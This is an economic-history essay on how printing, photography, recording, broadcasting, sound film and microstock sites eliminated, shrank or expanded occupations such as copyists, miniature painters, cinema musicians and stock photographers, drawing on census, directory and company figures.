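Copyists of books probably count as eliminated, assuming that the number of paid copyists fell about as fast as the number of manuscripts. The number of dated manuscripts was still falling by a fifth every five years when Needham's series ends, and at that rate it would have been 80 per cent below its peak by about 1500.

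Printing clearly expanded as an occupation, since Europe had no printers before Gutenberg and presses had operated in about 250 towns by 1500. Without headcounts, we can't classify the other three occupations as eliminated, shrunk or expanded.

| Occupation | Headcount | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copyists of books | Probably eliminated | Dated manuscripts fell by 70 per cent in twenty years |
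| Illuminators | Unknown | Printed books brought new work at first |
| Clerks | Unknown | Bank clerks' pay showed no lasting fall |
| Printers | Expanded | Presses spread to about 250 towns in fifty years |
| Scholars | Unknown | Professors' pay rose, most of all in the sciences, and was not tiered |

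## How photography replaced miniature painting and created a larger trade

Painters often made portrait miniatures in watercolour on ivory. People gave them to lovers and friends and kept them in lockets or brooches, sometimes with a lock of the sitter's hair. Lester writes in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting* that some royal families studied one before agreeing to a marriage. A miniature cost less than a full-size portrait, according to Meer's *British portrait miniatures*, but it was still a luxury.

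Photographers sold likenesses for the same purpose as miniature painters, and in much the same packaging. In October 1854, a Mr Elsbee spent a week in the Welsh town of Carmarthen selling daguerreotypes in leather cases, gold lockets and breast pins. He promised them "in a few minutes" in an advertisement that appears in Bromley House's *A Faithful Likeness Appendix Part B* (2022). Six months later, a photographer in St Leonards on Sea offered to blend customers' hair with their portraits, according to Sussex PhotoHistory's *An Outline History of Professional Photography in Sussex from 1841 to 1855*. In the United States, miniatures and daguerreotypes came in the same velvet-lined cases, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art.

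### What a likeness cost

Miniatures had no standard price because so much depended on the painter's reputation. Richard Beard, who opened England's first photographic portrait studio in London in 1841, charged about a guinea (21 shillings) for a small daguerreotype. That was more than a week's pay for a semi-skilled worker, based on wages given by the photography historian Jay (1982). Prices then fell, and by 1855 a Hastings reporter thought portraits were so cheap that few families were without a collection of them.

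The carte de visite, a paper print of about 8.5 by 5 centimetres on a small card, brought the next big fall in price. The Paris photographer André Disdéri patented it in 1854. His camera put several portraits on one negative, which he could print as often as customers liked. In the 1860s, a dozen cartes often cost no more than Beard had charged for one daguerreotype.

Photographers also worked much faster than painters. William Ross, the leading court miniaturist of Queen Victoria's early reign, painted about 2,200 miniatures in a career of more than forty years, or roughly one a week. A photographer who took ten portraits a day, 300 days a year, would have produced 3,000 a year, about sixty times Ross's rate. At that rate, photographers could outnumber the earlier miniature painters only if customers bought more than about sixty times as many portraits.

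### Reading the Edinburgh directories

The trade directories of Edinburgh suggest that customers did buy that many. EdinPhoto's *Edinburgh Trades* counts the businesses listed under each heading at ten-year intervals:

| Heading | 1840 | 1870 | 1880 | 1910 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature painters | 12 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Portrait painters | 26 | 24 | 31 | 13 | 3 |
| Photographers | 0 | 41 | 43 | 63 | 22 |
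| Artists | 12 | 44 | 78 | 139 | 38 |
| All four | 50 | 112 | 156 | 221 | 64 |

The Edinburgh figures can support different conclusions, depending on which businesses and years a writer chooses. The number of miniature painters fell by 75 per cent from 1840 to 1870, which suggests elimination. But the number of portrait painters rose by 19 per cent from 1840 to 1880, which suggests that painters had little to fear. All four rows added together show expansion up to 1910, when Edinburgh had more than four times as many of these businesses as in 1840. By 1940 most of that growth had gone, and the number of photography businesses had fallen by two-thirds since 1910.

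Even the fall in miniature painting is hard to classify. The number of miniature painters fell by 67 per cent between 1840 and 1880, so the occupation counts as shrunk. If the 1880 directory had listed two fewer painters, the fall would have been 83 per cent and the occupation would count as eliminated.

The directories also list businesses, not people. The 1861 census counted about 90 photographers in Sussex, while a directory published the next year listed 37 studios. If Edinburgh's studios were of similar size, about 100 photographers worked in the 41 listed there in 1870.

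Some of the changes may only be in what painters called themselves. The number of landscape painters in Edinburgh fell from 15 in 1870 to 2 in 1910, while the number of artists more than tripled. Many landscape painters had probably started calling themselves artists. Portrait painters may have done the same, which would explain part of their fall from 31 to 13 between 1880 and 1910.

The falls after 1910 are weak evidence about the effect of cameras in particular. Boot and shoe makers fell by 67 per cent between 1910 and 1940, about as much as photographers, and clock and watch makers fell by 76 per cent. Larger firms, the war or changes in the directories could have affected all of these trades. Photographers also faced customers who could take their own pictures with cheap cameras, but we can't separate that effect in this table.

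### Miniatures at the Royal Academy

London's Royal Academy held a large art exhibition every year. The usual figures for miniatures shown there are more than 300 in 1830 and 33 in 1870, a fall of about 89 per cent. In *The English Miniature*, a review of a scholarly history of the same name, Quennell (1982) reports that the Academy showed over 200 miniatures by some thirty artists in 1838.

If these counts are comparable, the number of miniatures had dropped by about a third before anyone could buy a daguerreotype. The Academy may have had an unusual year in 1830 or 1838, or the people counting may have defined miniatures differently. But even from 1838, the number fell by more than 80 per cent in thirty-two years. If the number of painters fell as fast as the number of pictures, miniature painting counts as eliminated in Britain as a whole.

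Writers disagree about when miniature painting declined. Lester says miniatures were rare at the Academy by the late 1850s, while Quennell says they began to lose their popular appeal only in the 1860s. The Edinburgh numbers fit Quennell's date better. The number of miniature painters there fell from 12 to 8 in the first twenty years of photography, and from 8 to 3 in the 1860s, when cartes became popular. These cheap paper prints may therefore have hurt miniature painters more than the daguerreotype did, though a difference of a few names in one city is weak evidence.

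### How patents held photographers back

A photographer needed much less training than a miniature painter, but in England and Wales also needed a licence. The French government made the daguerreotype process public on 19 August 1839. Daguerre had patented it in England and Wales five days earlier (Pritchard 2010, *The development and growth of British photographic manufacturing and retailing 1839-1914*).

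Beard, a former coal merchant, acquired this patent and sold licences for particular towns. William Constable paid £1,000 for Brighton and had almost no competition there for ten years. Jay puts the usual price of a licence at about £200, or six years' wages for a semi-skilled worker. A few photographers seem to have worked without a licence. In St Leonards, Richard Beauford sold "Miniatureotype Portraits" and avoided the word daguerreotype, probably because he feared a lawsuit.

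William Henry Fox Talbot, an English landowner, had invented a different process that used paper, and he patented that too. In 1852, he let amateurs use it freely but still charged professional portrait photographers £100 to £150 a year. The sculptor Frederick Scott Archer had published a better process in 1851, which made sharp negatives on glass with a sticky substance called collodion. Archer did not patent it, but Talbot claimed that it infringed his patent and threatened photographers who used it.

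Both obstacles soon disappeared. The daguerreotype patent expired in August 1853. On 20 December 1854, the London photographer Silvester Laroche beat Talbot in court, and anyone could then use collodion without paying.

The photography boom began before the verdict, though Jay writes that photography "instantly boomed" after it. Brighton had one studio in 1851, and a directory for 1854 listed ten. According to Pritchard, London had fewer than twenty portrait studios until 1853 and nearly 180 by 1859.

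It is harder to tell how much of this growth came from the end of the patents, because they ended just as collodion was making portraits cheaper. According to Jay, American photographers worked without such restrictions, and there were nearly 700 of them in 1850, when England and Wales had about 50. Over the next decade, the number of photographers grew 3.8-fold in the United States and 58-fold in England and Wales. Photographers in both countries could use collodion, so the patents probably explain much of the difference.

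The lack of a patent was apparently not enough to create a large trade while portraits were still expensive. Daguerre's patent did not apply in Scotland, yet the Edinburgh directory for 1850 lists only two photographers. London had about twelve times as many people and fewer than twenty studios, so Edinburgh was hardly better supplied for its size. The directory may have missed people who took photographs alongside another trade.

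### Who became a photographer

Jay collected census counts of photographers in England and Wales:

| Year | Photographers | Women among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 51 | 1 |
| 1861 | 2,957 | 168 |
| 1871 | 4,715 | 694 |
| 1881 | 6,661 | 1,309 |
| 1891 | About 10,550 | 2,469 |
| 1901 | 14,999 | 3,851 |
| 1911 | 16,915 | 5,016 |

Jay's printed list merges the entries for 1881 and 1891. Its counts match the number and percentage of women Jay gives elsewhere for 1881, so they belong to that year. The total for 1891 comes from the same percentages.

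The number of photographers grew fivefold between 1861 and 1901 while the population grew by about 60 per cent, so the occupation clearly expanded, but the exact numbers are less certain. Pritchard gives 2,534 photographers for 1861, about 400 fewer than Jay. Jay also warns that the counts include some other studio workers and omit people who combined photography with another trade, such as dentists and ice cream sellers. The 1851 figure of 51 is therefore probably too low, which would exaggerate the growth that followed.

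Many of the new photographers had no training as artists. Constable had been a draper and a surveyor. Other early photographers in Sussex included a chemist, a picture-frame maker and a watchmaker. Beard's main rival in London, Antoine Claudet, was a glass merchant, according to Spartacus Educational's *The History of Photography in Brighton*. Chemists had an advantage because they already sold most of the materials. Once patents no longer restricted the trade, it took little money to start. In 1853, a Brighton shop sold a complete set of equipment for four guineas, less than a two-hundredth of what Constable had paid for his licence.

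Women's share of the trade rose from about 6 per cent in 1861 to 26 per cent in 1901. A common explanation is that ready-made dry plates, introduced around 1880, spared photographers the messy work of coating glass. Jay rejects this because women had already been entering the trade quickly for twenty years. Jay also writes that men entered at a faster rate than women in the 1880s and 1890s, but according to the same census figures, the number of women nearly tripled between 1881 and 1901, while the number of men doubled.

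This influx fits Autor and Thompson's theory, but the census did not record what photographers earned, so we can't check whether pay fell, as the theory also predicts.

Photography also created work outside the studio. Pritchard cites a count of 38 makers of photographic equipment, 28 dealers and 17 makers of chemicals in London in 1861, compared with 284 photographers. Most of the workshops were small, and one writer described the typical camera maker as a master with one man and three boys.

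### What miniature painters did next

Some miniature painters found work with the photographers who had taken their customers. Early photographs had no colour, so studios paid artists to add it. According to EdinPhoto, several photographers in Edinburgh offered portraits "finished in oils, watercolours or crayons". Colouring complemented photography, since customers might want any extra portrait coloured. The number of artists in the Edinburgh directory rose from 8 in 1850 to 33 in 1860, as the first photographers were opening studios. Some of those artists may have earned a living by colouring photographs, but the directory doesn't record what work they did.

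Lester writes that many miniaturists were forced into this work, which suggests they did not see it as a better job. Others offered both miniature and photographic portraits or became photographers themselves. Samuel Lock, who painted miniatures in Brighton and London until about 1854, became a partner in the photographic firm Lock and Whitfield.

*Portraiture in Sussex*, by Orams and Simkin, traces several other careers. Richard Buckner moved from miniatures to large portraits and was reportedly earning over £6,000 a year by the early 1860s. Charles Basebe painted miniatures at least until 1864 and exhibited until 1879, but he left his widow less than £300, and several of his sons became photographers. Daniel Byrne was still painting miniatures in Brighton around 1880. In Scotland, Kenneth MacLeay lost business to photography until Queen Victoria noticed his work in 1864, according to Royal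 Collection Trust's *Queen Victoria (1819-1901)*. These men's fortunes varied widely, but four careers are too few to show whether the occupation became tiered.

Orams and Simkin also list about seventy miniature painters with links to Sussex and the years each was active. Thirteen first appear between 1820 and 1839, nine between 1840 and 1859, and only four between 1860 and 1879. Seven of the first thirteen were still working as artists in 1869, thirty years after the daguerreotype became public. At least in Sussex, then, many established painters carried on while few young people joined them. The list includes some people whose only link to the county was being born there, and it probably leaves out painters who gave up early and left no record.

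Then miniature painting came back. Twenty new names appear in the Sussex list between 1880 and 1899, fifteen of them women's. In 1896, a group of artists founded the Society of Miniature Painters, which still holds an annual exhibition. Arthur Esme Collings, a photographer and one leader of the revival, began selling painted miniatures at his studios around 1897. A magazine writer explained in 1899 that people no longer accepted a coloured photograph as a substitute for a real miniature.

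The revival was small. Edinburgh had 2 miniature painters in 1890, 6 in 1910 and 1 in 1930. The revival also came too late for most of the people photography had hurt. A painter who was 40 when the daguerreotype appeared would have been 97 when the society opened.

### Whether the camera changed painting

Imas argues that painters responded to the camera by turning to Impressionism and abstraction. That is a claim about style, and it is harder to test than a claim about jobs. The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann similarly argues in *When Machines Change Art* that photography led to modern art by making people rethink what art was.

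*Creative Photography* (Gernsheim, 1962) names Degas, Toulouse-Lautrec, Utrillo and Sickert among the painters who learned a new way of seeing from the camera. This is evidence that photographs gave painters ideas, but it doesn't show that painters gave up realism because photographers had taken over the market for it.

The timing does not fit that story well either. Gernsheim writes that painters at first became more naturalistic to compete with photographs. In his account, they gradually stopped depicting the visible world only after the First World War, some eighty years after the daguerreotype. The Impressionists changed their style earlier, but their first group exhibition, in 1874, still came thirty-five years after the daguerreotype. Over such long periods, many other developments could have changed painting, such as portable paint tubes and the arrival of Japanese prints. Photography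 also spread so quickly that there was no comparable group of painters without it.

Painting also influenced photography. From about 1885 to 1915, many photographers used soft focus and visible brushwork to make their photographs look like paintings.

Many miniature painters moved closer to exact likeness, even though they had the strongest reason to move away from it. In the United States, they had been giving their work a sharper focus and a higher finish even before 1839. The Metropolitan Museum of Art quotes Harry Wehle, one of its former scholars, who wrote in 1927 that the miniature faced the photograph "like a bird before a snake" and imitated it until it was swallowed. A new style would probably not have saved them, because their customers wanted a recognisable face to carry around, and an Impressionist miniature would have been worse for that than a photograph.

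## How recording and broadcasting let one performer serve a whole market

A singer on a record or on the radio could reach London and Edinburgh at once, so musicians in small towns began to compete with the best in the country. A portrait photographer, however, had to meet every customer, so even a famous London studio took little work from studios in Edinburgh.

Rosen's 1981 model of superstars starts from the differences in talent that Autor and Thompson's model leaves out. It explains why the best performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good.

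### How small differences in talent become large differences in pay

Clement (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, explains that Rosen's argument rests on two conditions. The first is that quantity can't replace quality. Hearing several mediocre singers, for example, is not as good as hearing one great one. Bricklayers are different, because a builder can replace ten who work 10 per cent faster than average with eleven average ones, so the faster ones can't earn much more than 10 per cent extra. The second condition is that a performer can serve many more people at little extra cost.

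Suppose there are 100 towns, each with 1,000 people and one singer. Everyone buys one performance a year and would pay $1 for an ordinary singer or $1.10 for the best one. While all music is live, the singers perform only in their own towns. The best singer earns $1,100 a year and the others earn $1,000 each.

Now suppose all 100 singers can sell recordings everywhere, and copies cost almost nothing to make. The ordinary singers undercut each other until their recordings are nearly free. The best singer can still charge 10 cents more than they do, which comes to $10,000 from 100,000 customers.

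| | Live music only | With recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Best singer | $1,100 | About $10,000 |
| Each of the other 99 | $1,000 | Almost nothing |
| All 100 singers | $100,100 | About $10,000 |

The 10-cent difference is now multiplied by 100,000 instead of 1,000, even though the best singer has not improved. Real markets are less extreme because people have different tastes and want to hear more than one singer.

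How much of the $10,000 the singer gets depends on competition between employers. If only one company could make recordings, the singer could otherwise only perform live, so the company would not have to pay much more than $1,100. Two rival companies would bid against each other until they paid the best singer about $10,000 more than an ordinary one.

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a version of the model in which theatres of different sizes compete for performers. The best performers end up in the largest theatres, where their extra talent brings in the most money. Koenig assumes that talent and theatre size both follow Pareto distributions, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. The share of performers who earn more than an amount *w* is then

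share = C × w⁻ᵏ

where *C* depends on demand, and *k* is smaller when large audiences are easier to serve. If *k* is 3, one in every 1,000 performers who earn over $10,000 also earns over $100,000. If a new technology lowers *k* to 2, ten in every 1,000 do. Meanwhile, *C* may fall because the stars' larger audiences leave less demand for everyone else. If total demand does not grow enough to make up for this, performers in the middle earn less and some leave the occupation.

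Clement also describes a related model by the economists Boldrin and Levine, in which cheaper copying at first raises pay for all performers at the same rate and only later pushes out the weaker ones. If they are right, forecasters can learn little about how most performers will end up from rising pay in the early years of a technology.

### Television and the performers below the top

The arrival of American television was nearly an experimental test of this model. Until videotape appeared in 1956, stations broadcast most shows live from a studio near the antenna, because recordings looked poor and stations had few good ways to relay shows to each other. A new station therefore gave performers in its area a much larger audience, while performers elsewhere kept working in theatres.

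Koenig matched station records to census data on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets between 1940 and 1970. The study uses difference-in-differences to compare areas that gained stations with areas that did not. The government ordered launches by fixed characteristics such as population, so a local boom in entertainment could not bring a launch forward. In 1948, it found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. This left a group of places that had been next in line for a station but didn't get one.

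Each station raised the share of local entertainers who were among the best-paid 1 per cent of all American workers from about 4 per cent to 8 per cent. The share with pay between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and the share with very low pay rose. This pattern is an example of tiering. Koenig found no gain at the top among entertainers in places where the freeze had blocked a station, or among doctors, engineers and managers in places that had a station.

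The local effect disappeared once stations could buy taped shows. Television at first enlarged the market for Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian, and he became a star on a Los Angeles station. But he failed to become famous nationally and lost his place as the market grew further. By the 1960s, he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings.

Where people could receive a television signal, local employment of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 22 per cent. In an earlier draft, Koenig also found that television cut spending at county fairs on grandstand shows but not on rides and sweets. This supports the idea that viewers were replacing live shows with similar ones on television.

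Top performers' pay grew much less than their audiences. Koenig estimates in the draft that a station nearly tripled the audience of the largest local shows and doubled their revenue, while pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers rose by about 20 per cent. Most of the extra revenue must therefore have gone to people other than the star. Top pay hardly changed in areas with a single station and rose sharply only where several stations competed for performers, as in the example of the two record companies.

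Early recording stars may have had the same problem. Brooks (1997) notes that the founder of Columbia, one of the first record companies, died a millionaire, while the man who led its studio orchestra ended up teaching music in his old age. Even the most successful studio singers of the time seem to have been comfortable but middle-class.

Koenig's draft greatly overstates how much of the later growth in stars' pay the model can explain. Koenig estimates an elasticity of 0.17, so top pay rises by 0.17 per cent when the audience grows by 1 per cent. Audiences for major shows grew about 200-fold by 2010. In the draft, Koenig multiplies 200 by 0.17 and concludes that larger audiences raised top incomes 34-fold, or two-thirds of the actual 50-fold rise. But an elasticity works as an exponent, so the predicted rise is 200 to the power of 0.17, or only about 2.5-fold. The later version omits this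 calculation. Unless the elasticity is much higher for national audiences than for local ones, most of the rise had other causes.

### Radio in cities and small towns

Radio does not seem to have reduced the number of jobs for performers in the 1920s, although the superstar model predicts fewer jobs when one performer can serve everyone. The first licensed commercial station in the United States opened in Pittsburgh in 1920. By 1930, signals reached areas where 88 per cent of the population lived, and anyone who had bought a set could hear music for free.

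Mauri's *Radio Killed the Dancehall Star* studied how radio ownership affected the number of musicians in about 3,000 counties. The 1930 census asked households whether they had a radio. Counties where many people bought radios also differed in other ways, so Mauri used only the part of radio ownership that ground conductivity and hills predict. AM radio signals travel further over ground that conducts electricity well and less far over hills, so some counties had better reception for reasons unconnected with music.

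Across all counties, radio had no clear effect on the number of musicians. It increased the number in counties where 30 to 40 per cent of people lived in urban areas and reduced it in counties that were more than 80 per cent urban. Mauri argues that city residents already had plenty of live music and used radio as a cheap substitute, while people elsewhere heard professional music regularly for the first time and wanted more of it. This resembles Bessen's account of cotton, in which demand grew quickly while people still owned few clothes.

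The method is weaker in farming areas because soil affects crops as well as radio signals, so it may also have affected how much people could spend on music. This objection applies less to the result for large cities.

Mauri's figures for the number of musicians also seem to have the wrong units. Mauri reports that musicians were 0.94 per cent of the population in 1920 and 1.1 per cent in 1930. That would mean 1.35 million musicians among about 123 million Americans in 1930. Koenig counts an average of only 49 performers of all kinds per 100,000 people, or 0.049 per cent. Mauri's figures are much more plausible as musicians per 1,000 people, which gives about 100,000 musicians in 1920 and 135,000 in 1930.

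The same doubt affects the size of the results. Mauri estimates that, in a county that was 90 per cent urban, an increase of 10 percentage points in radio ownership lowered the figure for musicians by 0.05. That is a fall of about 5 per cent from an average of 1.1, but if the units differ and the true average is 0.11, it is a fall of 45 per cent, which is hard to believe. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

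Whichever units are right, the number of musicians grew by about 17 per cent relative to the population during the decade. But the 1930 census did not separate people with jobs from those without, so some of these musicians may have been out of work. Later counts are hard to compare with these because, as Koenig points out, the definition of employment changed after 1930 and the census category used to separate music teachers from performers varied a lot from one census to the next.

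Mauri did not study pay, so we can't tell whether radio made the occupation tiered as well as larger.

### Cinema musicians and sound film

Cinemas had been one of the main employers of musicians. Early exhibitors tried showing films without music, but audiences missed it, and cinemas became "a source of great employment" for musicians, according to their union's journal, International Musician (1931). A film was a cheap copy of a performance, but each showing still needed live music. Film was therefore a complement to live music until the late 1920s, when studios began putting the music on the film.

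About 20,000 musicians worked in American cinemas in 1928. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, quotes a government estimate that 9,885 of them, or about half, lost their jobs within two years. In New York, the number of musicians working in theatres fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

The Depression began in the middle of this period, so it might also have caused some of the losses. To separate its effect from that of sound films, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) studied Washington, D.C., because the Depression seemed to have hurt it less than any other city of its size. All of Washington's cinemas had also installed sound, which was not yet true everywhere. In the cinemas for white audiences, 108 musicians had lost their jobs, or 60 per cent. In those for Black audiences, 21 had, or 91 per cent. Overall, about 64 per cent of the musicians had lost their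 jobs, a larger share than in the country as a whole, despite the city's stronger economy.

The number of projectionists in Washington stayed about the same. If cinemas had been cutting staff because of falling sales, projectionists should have lost jobs too. The comparison is imperfect because sound also changed projectionists' work. In most unionised cinemas, two licensed operators replaced one operator and a boy helper, which could have hidden some losses. But cinemas were not short of customers when the layoffs began. In July 1929, the general manager of the Fox studio said that cinemas were doing 30 per cent more business than in 1928.

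Sound film therefore probably caused most of the job losses, while the Depression made it harder for the musicians to find other work. In Britain, there was too little evidence to separate the two effects. Hansard (1931) records that 4,478 people had registered as unemployed musicians that June, but the labour minister had no information on how many had lost work because of talking films.

The losses were especially harmful because they happened so quickly. Normal retirement would have reduced the occupation by only about 5 per cent in two years. The other cinema musicians who left had to find new work, and few of the jobs open to them paid as well. Cinema musicians in Washington earned about $75 to $90 a week, while doormen in the same cinemas earned about $20. One pianist from a small cinema, out of work since October 1930, had taken a civil service examination to become a translator. His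 family sometimes did not know where the next day's food would come from.

Some new work appeared in the film studios. The *New York Times* argued in April 1929 that the crisis was over, because studios that had once employed two to four musicians now kept two or more orchestras. But there were only a few studios, compared with thousands of cinemas. Composers who wrote for the studios did much better. George and Ira Gershwin, for example, accepted $100,000 from Fox to write the music and lyrics for their first sound film.

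Cinema musicians count as an occupation that shrank, based on the figures for 1931. The job losses in Washington suggest that the national total fell further as the remaining cinemas converted to sound.

### Film actors after the silent era

Copies of silent films already reached the whole world, so sound did not enlarge actors' audiences the way television enlarged entertainers' audiences. But sound changed the skills actors needed, because they now had to speak. This made some foreign stars less useful to American studios. Emil Jannings, for example, had a German accent that many Americans could not understand.

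Hanssen (2020) found in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* that the switch from silent to sound films ended many more acting careers than usual, among minor actors as well as major stars. Yet the number of actors working in films rose substantially. An occupation can therefore grow while many of the people already in it lose their careers.

In one of the best-known cases, a preview audience laughed at the slight voice of John Gilbert, a romantic lead in silent films, and his career never recovered. But *The Birth of the Talkies* rejects the idea that this happened to most silent stars, and notes that Gary Cooper and Joan Crawford became more popular in the sound era. This is compatible with Hanssen's finding, since the number of careers that end can rise a lot even if most continue.

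Hanssen's headcount covers only film actors. Talking films could also replace plays better than silent films could. At a June 1929 convention of managers of local theatre companies, twenty of twenty-two complained that talking films were destroying their business. The head of the stage actors' union, however, said sound had caused no unemployment among actors. Without a count of stage actors, it isn't clear whether the total number of actors grew.

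### What the musicians' union won

The American Federation of Musicians, the main musicians' union, first appealed to the public. Some 600 newspapers carried its advertisement of a robot plucking a harp beside a weeping muse and a howling dog, according to TIME's *Music* column. In the caption, the union asked whether the robot was a success as a substitute for real music. Joseph Weber, the union's president, thought resisting new technology was futile and told members that the industry would want live musicians again within a year or so.

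Some members took more direct action by picketing cinemas, and in May 1929 the San Francisco branch sued to stop cinemas from using sound equipment unless they also employed organists or orchestras. The lawsuit failed. The musicians could not pressure cinema owners by refusing to play, because the owners no longer needed them.

James Petrillo, who replaced Weber in 1940, targeted record companies, which still needed the union's members to make new records. The union stopped its members from recording from 1942 to 1944 and again in 1948. Brooks, reviewing a history of the union by James Kraft, writes that Petrillo's stated aim in 1942 was to destroy the recording industry because it was taking work from live musicians. Petrillo refused to end the 1942 strike even when President Roosevelt asked him to.

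The industry survived, but the union forced employers to set up large royalty funds for musicians who had lost work to the new technologies. Seeking these funds was more realistic than trying to stop recording, because cheap copies could stay on sale while displaced musicians received a share of the revenue. To win the funds, members who made records gave up that work during the strikes.

The union also lost political support. In 1942, Petrillo stopped a national broadcast by a children's orchestra at Interlochen, Michigan, because its players did not belong to the union. In *The Musicians and Petrillo*, Leiter (1953) traces the Lea Act, which limited the union's power over broadcasters, to this dispute.

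It is hard to say how many live jobs the strikes saved, because they covered the whole country at once and left no unaffected group of musicians for comparison. They did not restore the cinema orchestras or stop records and broadcasts from spreading. But the musicians won more than the scribes of Genoa had in 1472, because record companies still needed musicians to make new recordings, while printers could produce new books without scribes.

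## How open entry changed stock photography and recorded music

The record companies that Petrillo fought also decided who could make a record, because few musicians could pay for studio time, promotion and national distribution themselves. Photo agencies had similar power over which pictures reached magazines and advertisers. Around 2000, cheap digital equipment and online shops began to let musicians and photographers sell their work without first being chosen by a company.

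When anyone can sell, the number of sellers rises and buyers have more to choose from. Unless spending grows as fast as the number of sellers, average income per seller falls. This dilution can happen even if no single seller becomes a star.

### The one-dollar photograph

A stock photograph is an existing picture that an agency licenses to many customers, such as a picture of a handshake for a brochure. In the 1990s, agencies offered two main kinds of licence. The price of a rights-managed licence depended on how and for how long the customer used the picture. A royalty-free licence let the customer use the picture repeatedly for a single fee.

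By 2005, Getty Images had almost three-quarters of the royalty-free market. Its average royalty-free licence cost roughly $270 to $290, based on the revenue and sales in Selling Stock's *Getty Acquires Stockbyte For $135 Million*. That year, the website iStockphoto charged $1.

When iStockphoto began in 2000, designers used it to swap pictures for free. *Getty Moves To Micropayments* (Pickerell, 2006) cites estimates that the site took in $5 million to $8 million in 2005. At $1 each, that means 5 to 8 million licences, at least three times as many as Getty sold through the creative section of its own site. But the revenue was only 2 to 3 per cent of what Getty earned from royalty-free pictures.

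Getty bought iStockphoto in February 2006 for $50 million. By then the largest files cost up to $40, and photographers received 20 per cent of the fee, or 20 cents on a $1 picture. Selling large numbers of very cheap licences became known as microstock.

Some people in the industry argued that microstock would only attract customers who could not afford ordinary licences. Pickerell was sceptical, because sellers had said the same about royalty-free pictures about fifteen years earlier, and many rights-managed customers had then switched to them. A customer who switched from $270 pictures to $1 pictures would have to license 270 times as many to spend the same amount.

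When professionals wondered how anyone could afford to sell so cheaply, Pickerell answered that many sellers were designers who had already covered the cost of making the pictures through an earlier project. Selling them again took only the time to upload them and add keywords. The elasticity condition assumes that the price covers the labour in each unit, but these sellers could accept far less than a professional would spend to hire models and take the same picture.

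### What contributors earned at Shutterstock

Shutterstock, iStockphoto's main rival, sold many of its pictures by subscription. In 2017, one plan cost $2,388 a year for 750 downloads a month, or about 27 cents a picture for a customer who used the full allowance. Pickerell followed the company's finances in *Shutterstock Reports $235.5 Million For 2013* (2014), *Shutterstock 2016 Financial Results* (2017) and *Shutterstock 2018 Financial Results* (2019):

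| | 2013 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 55,000 | 190,000 | 650,000 |
| Images in the library | 33 million | 116 million | 242 million |
| Share of revenue paid to contributors | 28% | 28% | 26.7% |
| Total paid to contributors | $66 million | $138 million | $166 million |
| Average for each contributor | $1,200 | $728 | $256 |

Shutterstock paid out two and a half times as much to contributors in 2018 as in 2013, but it had almost twelve times as many of them. Average earnings fell because the library grew much faster than sales. In 2016, for example, the number of images rose by 63 per cent and the number of downloads by 14 per cent. Lower prices did not cause the fall, since revenue per download rose from $2.43 in late 2013 to $3.40 in late 2018, partly because customers bought more video.

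The 2013 average covers only active contributors, while the later averages may include people who had stopped uploading. Pickerell also divides a whole year's payments by the number of contributors at the end of the year, although many had joined only recently. Dividing by the average number of contributors during the year gives about $950 for 2016 and $330 for 2018, which is still a fall of about 65 per cent.

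Earnings per picture avoid both problems. Shutterstock had 73 downloads for every 100 images in its library in the third quarter of 2014, and 18 by the end of 2018. These ratios overstate the chance that an image sold in a given quarter, because popular images sold many times and others not at all. Pickerell treats the two as the same.

Earnings were also uneven. At least 3,000 contributors had more than 10,000 images each in 2018, so less than 1 per cent of contributors supplied at least 12 per cent of the library. Shutterstock also pays a higher rate to people who license more work in a year. But no individual dominates the market as a famous singer does. According to Shutterstock's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its five highest earners together accounted for less than 3 per cent of downloads. Customers usually search for a subject, such as a handshake, and have no reason to care who took the picture.

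### The failed merger of Getty and Shutterstock

Getty agreed in January 2025 to merge with Shutterstock, whose library had grown to some 450 million images. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) approved the merger on one condition, that Shutterstock sell its editorial business, which supplies pictures of news, sport and celebrities. Dina (2026), in *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*, reports that the United States cleared the deal but wrongly describes it as blocked in Britain. Getty refused the CMA's condition and ended the agreement in July 2026, so the two companies remain competitors. In the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026), Margot Daly, who led the inquiry, called this a commercial choice and pointed out that the companies had earlier offered to sell the same business.

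The CMA expected Adobe, Canva and AI image generators to provide enough competition in stock pictures, but it expected the merged company to have about half of the British market or more in editorial pictures, where new rivals would find it hard to enter. According to the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), news organisations do not regard social media as a good alternative, because they worry about authenticity, quality and licensing. Few people can supply reliable pictures of the week's football matches, whereas a hobbyist can take a stock picture of a handshake at home.

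### American photographers since 2004

In 2004, when microstock was still tiny, photographers held about 129,000 jobs in the United States, according to Edinformatics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Photographers* gives a figure of 145,000 for 2025, a rise of 12 per cent. Total American employment grew about 17 per cent over the same period, so photography did not expand in the sense used here, but it did not shrink either.

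The share of photographers who are self-employed rose from "more than half" in 2004 to 67 per cent in 2025. That left about 48,000 employees, slightly fewer than the 50,620 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in a separate survey in May 2019. Between 2019 and 2025, the median pay of employed photographers rose 23 per cent, from $17.44 to $21.47 an hour, while consumer prices rose about 25 per cent. The pay figures exclude self-employed photographers, who are the most likely to have sold stock pictures.

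Very little of this can be attributed to stock sites. Smartphones, cheap digital cameras and cuts at newspapers affected photographers in the same years, and the effects of these causes can't be separated in national totals. Stock pictures were also a small part of the trade. Selling Stock estimated the whole royalty-free market at about $375 million in 2005. If agencies had passed all of it on to American photographers, each would have received about $2,900. Some specialists depended on stock sales and may have lost most of their income, but they were too few to change the totals much.

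Most of Shutterstock's contributors would not appear in these totals. In 2018, the company had more than four times as many contributors as the United States has photographers. The contributors lived around the world, some were illustrators or musicians, and many sold pictures as a hobby.

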